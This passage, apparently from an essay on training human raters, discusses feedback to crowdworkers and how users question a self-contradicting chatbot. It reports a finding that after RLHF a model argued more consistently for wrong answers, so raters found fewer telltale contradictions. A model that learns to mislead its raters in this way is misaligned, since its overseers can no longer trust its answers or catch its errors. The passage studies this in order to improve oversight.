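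Raters can also learn, unlike the frozen judge in the debate experiment. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) describes a simple way to teach them. Workers draw boxes around objects in images, and after some images they immediately see the correct boxes next to their own. A company could similarly tell raters when they have accepted a wrong answer and point out the sentence that misled them, which would also show them the model's mistakes.

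Training raters to spot errors is difficult because the model keeps learning from their labels. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, people often asked follow-up questions when ChatGPT contradicted itself. One person got two different years for Tesla's first car, questioned the chatbot for three more rounds and reached the right answer. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, the model sometimes contradicted itself before RLHF by arguing for one option and then defending the other. After RLHF, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, so raters trained to look for contradictions would have found fewer. Other warning signs could disappear in the same way, so a company would have to keep retraining its raters for as long as it trains the model on their labels.
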